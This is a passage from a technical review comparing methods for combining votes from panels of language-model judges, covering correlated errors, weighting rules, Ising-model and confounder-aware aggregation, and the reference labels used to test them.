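The inverse rule would differ from plurality much less often with an odd number of voters. In the earlier panel with one voter at 90% and four at 60%, the strong voter's average agreement rate is 58% and the others' is 53.5%. The resulting weights are so similar that any three voters outweigh the other two, so the inverse rule always gives the same answer as plurality. The gain also shrinks when there are more options, because independent voters seldom pick the same wrong one. In the simulation with ten options, plurality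 scored 95.5% and the inverse rule 96.5%.

### A larger margin without better decisions

*Beyond Majority Voting* proves that the inverse rule ranks above majority or plurality voting, which in turn ranks above the ordinary surprisingly popular rule, if the models err independently and are at least as good as random guessing. The ranking is by the correct option's expected margin, which is the average amount by which its votes exceed the number predicted under the rule. Under plurality voting, that number is in effect 1/k of the votes for each of k options.

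A higher expected margin doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose three independent voters are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions. Any two agree on 68% of questions, so the inverse rule multiplies every vote by 1.36, which raises the expected margin by 36%, and the ordinary rule multiplies every vote by 0.64, which lowers it by 36%. Both rules still choose the same answer as plurality every time, because multiplying all the votes by the same positive number can't change the winner.

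To improve on the inverse rule, the paper estimates the models' accuracies from the same counts and then uses the best weights for those accuracies. One version finds the accuracies that best reproduce the observed patterns of agreement, much like the three-voter formula. The other version treats the inverse rule's answers as correct and scores each model against them.

The researchers tested four strong models from different companies, including GPT-4o from OpenAI and Phi-4 from Microsoft, on three sets of questions. For UltraFeedback, the models judged which of two responses was better. MMLU is a large collection of four-option exam questions. The third set uses records from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. For this set, the models predicted whether a woman would listen to the next message for at least ten seconds.

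| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority or plurality | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Inverse surprising popularity | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.1% | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| Weights from estimated accuracies | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

Both ways of estimating accuracies gave the same results for these four models. Weighting the votes gave a real but small gain over plurality. On MMLU, for example, it corrected 1,821 of plurality's mistakes and introduced 659 new ones, out of about 110,000 questions. Using GPT-4o's answers alone would have been better still, but someone without an answer key would not have known which model to choose.

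The researchers repeated the test with 16 panels, each with either a strong or a weak model from each company. Weights fitted to the patterns of agreement beat majority rule in 47 of 48 comparisons, by up to 14.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from an ARMMAN panel with three weak models and Phi-4, where these weights scored 84.3% and majority rule scored 70.1%. The other way of estimating accuracies, which uses the inverse rule's answers as an answer key, scored only 68.5% on the same panel, probably because too many of those answers were wrong. The two label-free methods therefore differed by almost 16 points on the same votes, and the votes alone did not show which was better.

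The ordinary surprisingly popular rule also did better than the theory suggests. It beat majority rule on 15 of the 16 UltraFeedback panels, although it had the smallest expected margin in the theorem. If the models' errors had been symmetrical, it and the inverse rule would have broken ties in opposite ways, so they could hardly both have gained. A likely explanation is position bias, a preference for an option because of where it appears. On the ARMMAN questions, the weaker OpenAI model chose the first option 76% of the time and the weaker Qwen model only 21% of the time, and the researchers found similar biases on the other data sets. Both popularity rules compare a vote with how often the model gives that answer anyway, so they partly correct for this bias.

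Shared mistakes were much harder to correct. The researchers collected 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. Plurality was right on 17.2% of these, the inverse rule on 18.7% and the estimated weights on 24.8%. The gain from the weights is large, but random guessing among four options would be right on 25%. Adding the four weak models to the four strong ones lowered the accuracy of every rule on all three data sets.

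### Nine judges with two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a panel of language models falls short of independence. The panel had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In two tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each of these three tasks had 1,000 items, split equally among those on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. In a fourth task, RewardBench, which had fixed answers, the models chose the better of two responses.

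On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula for effective votes, the panel was worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. Five judges were already worth 1.96 on average, and at this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had erred independently. Kohli measured each judge's confusion matrix separately for the three levels of human disagreement, then drew each judge's vote at random from the matching matrix, 10,000 times per item, and took the majority vote each time.

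| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Plurality, if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Plurality, actual | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weights, with labels | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation-based weights, with labels | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
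| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The shortfall from independence on MNLI was 22 percentage points. Item difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of it with three levels of difficulty and 14% with ten. But an item that people find easy may be hard for every model, so this measure probably understates how much difficulty contributes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these cases they wrongly answered "contradiction", which was the correct answer for only a sixth of all items. The judges shared a bias, like the voters who say "yes" too often. The panel was still more accurate on items where all nine agreed (90.9%) than on the rest (63.1%), but if the judges had been independent, nearly every unanimous answer would have been right.

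Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation, which averaged 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Making the judges reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

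For comparison, Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random, and these were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This comparison favored people, because their own majority had supplied the correct answers.

Better aggregation closed little of the gap. Dawid and Skene's method did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed about 11% of the gap, but it made the panel worse on MNLI. Weights that accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI, even though Kohli used labels to set them.

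Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated judges. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because one of the tested schemes, which gave each judge a weight based on accuracy, had little chance of changing any decision. If the weight was the accuracy itself, a judge who was right 84% of the time counted only 1.2 times as much as one who was right 70% of the time. Log-odds weights would make the ratio about 2.

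Labels can also help by identifying the best single judge. Following that judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on both, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, less often than the panel. A group without labels for its task therefore couldn't safely have relied on it alone.

### Two baselines for the same problem

*Beyond Majority Voting* reports that label-free rules consistently beat voting, while Kohli reports that better aggregation hardly helps. The conclusions differ largely because the first compares each rule with plurality and the second with a hypothetical panel of independent judges. With 110,000 test questions, a one-point improvement over plurality can be statistically significant and still close only a small part of a 22-point gap to the independent panel.

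The panels also differed in how much their models varied in accuracy. Kohli's nine judges each got 64% to 72% of the MNLI items right, and when independent voters are that similar in accuracy, their best weights are nearly equal. The largest gains in *Beyond Majority Voting* came from panels that mixed strong and weak models. With four strong models, its best label-free rule gained 0.5 to 1.5 points, close to the 0.8 points that Dawid and Skene's method gained at best in Kohli's tests.

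It is still disputed whether a panel can beat its best member. The estimated weights beat the best member by about half a point on UltraFeedback and ARMMAN, but not on MMLU. Kohli's panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, less than the effect of chance. Both sets of results suggest that a panel is useful mainly because it protects against choosing a bad model when nobody knows which one is good.

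### Modelling which judges err together

Dawid and Skene's method and the estimated weights both assume that the judges vote independently once the correct answer is fixed. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) drops this assumption and uses an Ising model, which gives each pair of judges its own tendency to vote alike or differently.

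Let v(j) be 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise. If the correct answer is y, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

exp[sum of h(j, y)·v(j) over judges + sum of W(j, k, y)·v(j)·v(k) over pairs].

The number h(j, y) describes how readily judge j votes "yes", and W(j, k, y) describes how much more likely judges j and k are to vote "yes" together. Dividing the probability of the votes when "yes" is correct by their probability when "no" is correct, and taking logarithms, gives

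log-odds of "yes" = constant + sum of [h(j, yes) − h(j, no)]·v(j) + sum of [W(j, k, yes) − W(j, k, no)]·v(j)·v(k).

If the links between judges are the same for both answers, the last sum is zero and the best rule is again a weighted vote. The links still affect how to estimate the weights and cut-off. If the links depend on the answer, the best rule also needs a term for every pair of judges, so the meaning of one judge's "yes" depends on who else said "yes".

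The paper gives an example with three judges in which this dependence makes the majority answer probably wrong. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, and judge 2 usually differs from them. On one item, judge 1 votes "no" and the other two vote "yes". This pattern has a probability of 0.48% if "no" is correct and 0.02% if "yes" is correct. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, "yes" has only a 4% chance of being correct. A rule based on every judge's true error rates and an assumption of independence gives "yes" a 97% chance.

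The example is not very typical, because Judges 1 and 3 are much worse than chance on both kinds of item and the pattern in question occurs on only about one item in 400. The paper's table of probabilities implies that majority rule would be right on 16% of all items, the rule that uses the error rates but assumes independence on 84%, and the full model on 86%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing that two judges are usually wrong, and only about two percentage points come from knowing how the judges depend on each other.

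Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that dependence can matter when every judge is better than chance. A simplified version of their argument uses a large panel and two equally common kinds of item:

- When "no" is correct, 30% of the judges vote "yes".
- When "yes" is correct, 90% vote "yes" on four-fifths of the items, but on the other fifth they nearly all miss the point and only 10% vote "yes".

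Each judge is right on 70% of "no" items and 74% of "yes" items. When 10% of the votes are for "yes", a rule that assumes independence answers "no" with high confidence, so its accuracy can't exceed 90% however large the panel is. Someone who knew the full pattern would realise that 10% is too low for a "no" item, answer "yes", and almost always be right.

But the theorem compares rules that are given these probabilities. The votes alone would show three clusters of items, with about 10%, 30% and 90% of the judges voting "yes", though not that the lowest cluster belongs with the highest one. A label-free method can infer this only if its assumed model rules out the alternatives.

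In the paper's experiments, the method learned from unlabelled votes by six judges, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was factually correct. The accuracies are averages over 20 trials:

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 80% | 69% | 60% |
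| Label-free weights, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same links for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, links depend on the answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Gains of eight to ten points over majority rule are far larger than any Kohli found with nine judges. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks and most of the models differed and Kohli didn't test an Ising model. The comparison with majority rule leaves out the best single judge, so it doesn't show whether the Ising model made good use of the whole panel or mostly learned to follow its best members.

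The richest model needs many judges as well as many items. Six judges can produce 64 vote patterns, whose frequencies give 63 independent numbers for estimating the model's 43 parameters. Three judges would give only 7 numbers for 13 parameters, so the votes would fit many different sets of parameter values equally well.

### Separating quality from shared tastes

Judges can also make the same mistakes because they share a bias toward something other than quality, such as long answers. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality, noise, and one or more such hidden influences, called confounders.

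The version of CARE for numerical scores first calculates which judges' scores still move together after accounting for all the other judges. It then separates these links into a few direct ones between particular judges and broad patterns that affect many judges. The method assumes that the strongest broad pattern is quality, treats the rest as confounders, and weights the judges by how strongly their scores reflect the quality pattern.

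The method relies on this assumption in place of an answer key. If every judge gave more weight to length than to quality, length would produce the strongest pattern and the method would reward long answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, and suggest checking it against a small set of answers rated by people.

A second version, for judgements with two possible results, sorts the judges into three groups that seem roughly independent. It then looks for four hidden situations, such as a good long answer or a bad long answer, that would explain how the groups' scores vary together. This extends the three-voter comparison to cases where quality is not the only shared influence on the votes.

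The researchers used between 11 and 20 small models as judges. These are the accuracies on six data sets with two-option answers:

| Data set | Plurality | Averaging | Dawid–Skene | CARE, first version | CARE, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
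| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The second version beat both plurality and averaging on all six data sets. The first did worse than plurality on three of them, by more than eight points on SHP, a collection of human preferences between posts. Choosing between the versions by comparing their accuracy would require an answer key, but the paper gives a reason to choose the second in advance, since it was designed for answers of this kind.

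Averaging is much simpler and also did well, beating plurality on five data sets and almost matching it on the sixth. The judges gave scores from 0 to 9 or from −3 to 3, so averaging could use the strength of each opinion. The results of Dawid and Skene's method varied most. It was 10 points better than plurality on summaries but 15 points worse on both sets of PKU answers, possibly because it assumes that judges err independently and so gave too much weight to the wrong ones.

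The first version of CARE had the smallest average error on each of six further data sets with numerical ratings. The largest reduction in error the paper reports is 26.8%, relative to plurality on UltraFeedback, where voting discards most of the information in the scores. The reduction relative to averaging on the same data was 9%.

Some of the hidden influences CARE found were recognisable. On a set of peer reviews, one had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. In another test, the judges assessed worthless responses, such as "Thought process:", and often marked them as correct. Majority rule accepted that response 67% of the time, whereas the second version of CARE never did. The improvement was smaller on other worthless responses, and for one the share accepted fell only from 58% to 50%.

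### Using the questions and a few labels

The rules so far use only the judges' votes or scores. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) also uses the text of the question. It trains GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict how each judge will vote. The predictions must be based on a single estimate of which of two answers is correct and an estimate of each judge's skill. If most judges beat chance, the answer estimate that best predicts their votes should usually favour the correct answer. The method then combines this estimate with the votes using Bayes' rule. A penalty limits the influence of judges that report extreme probabilities.

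With eight to ten small judges, the method was right on 81.1% of the items in HaluEval, where the task is to spot invented facts in a conversation. Majority rule scored 76.2% and averaging 76.3%. On two other tasks, the gains over majority rule were 1.3 and 0.5 points. More than half the gain on HaluEval didn't require estimates of the judges' skill, because training GPT-2 only to imitate the majority's answers raised accuracy to 78.8%. The conversations evidently contained clues that the judges had missed but GPT-2 could learn from their combined votes.

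The method is only partly label-free. Sun and colleagues used 250 labelled items per task to choose its settings and which stage of training to keep. They also used labelled examples to remove judges that did little better than chance, two on one task and one on another. Removing these judges also helped majority rule, so an unfiltered vote might do worse than the published comparison shows.

Asking judges about each pair of responses in both orders helped more than most changes of voting rule. Some of the small judges favoured whichever response came first in comparisons from Chatbot Arena, so Sun and colleagues averaged each judge's results over the two orders. This raised the accuracy of majority rule from 63.9% to 66.3% and of averaging across judges from 63.2% to 66.8%. SkillAggregation then reached 66.9%, and the advantage of Dawid and Skene's method over majority rule fell from 0.8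 points to 0.1. The earlier gains from these two methods probably came partly from correcting position bias, which anyone can reduce without labels by asking twice as many questions.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) applies weighting to a slightly different task. One model writes many candidate answers to a question, other models score them, and a method called Weaver combines the scores to pick an answer. Weaver uses a small number of labels to estimate how reliable the scoring models are. According to curves fitted to the paper's results, Weaver would be right on about 84% of a set of college-level questions with 100 candidates each, compared with 72% for a plurality vote among the candidates.

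On a harder set of questions, the same calculation gives 69% for Weaver and 58% for plurality. Combining the scoring models without learned weights gives 68%. So about 10 of the 11 points of improvement came from having other models check the answers, and about one came from learning how much weight to give each of them.

### Where the reference answers came from

The shared errors in these experiments came from the ordinary training of models that people use, rather than from planted noise, although all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Every test still required questions with reference answers, and many of those answers were themselves decided by vote. In Kohli's main tests, the correct label for a sentence pair was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Across the three sets of 1,000 items, 28 items had an exact tie for first place, which the data set had broken by the order in which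 the labels were stored. Reversing all these ties changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

Ambiguous items can make judges look more correlated than they are. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the people gave the same answer as the judges. On 22 of those items, fewer than half the people chose the supposedly correct label. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear sentence. Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel was worth only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench.

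In Balasubramanian and colleagues' toxicity task, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic. The researchers chose half the comments from those that between a quarter and three-quarters of raters had called toxic. A panel's accuracy on these comments measures how well it predicts what most raters thought, not whether they were right. Another group of raters might have reversed many of the labels.

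Other reference answers had a firmer basis. The incorrect summaries contained deliberately inserted factual errors, and ARMMAN had recorded whether each woman listened to the message. The ARMMAN task was also the only one of these that involved predicting people's future behaviour, and the models had ten weeks of each woman's listening record. The best label-free rules beat majority rule by half a point on this task. On Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' forecasting questions, where the models had no comparable record, every rule had performed at chance.
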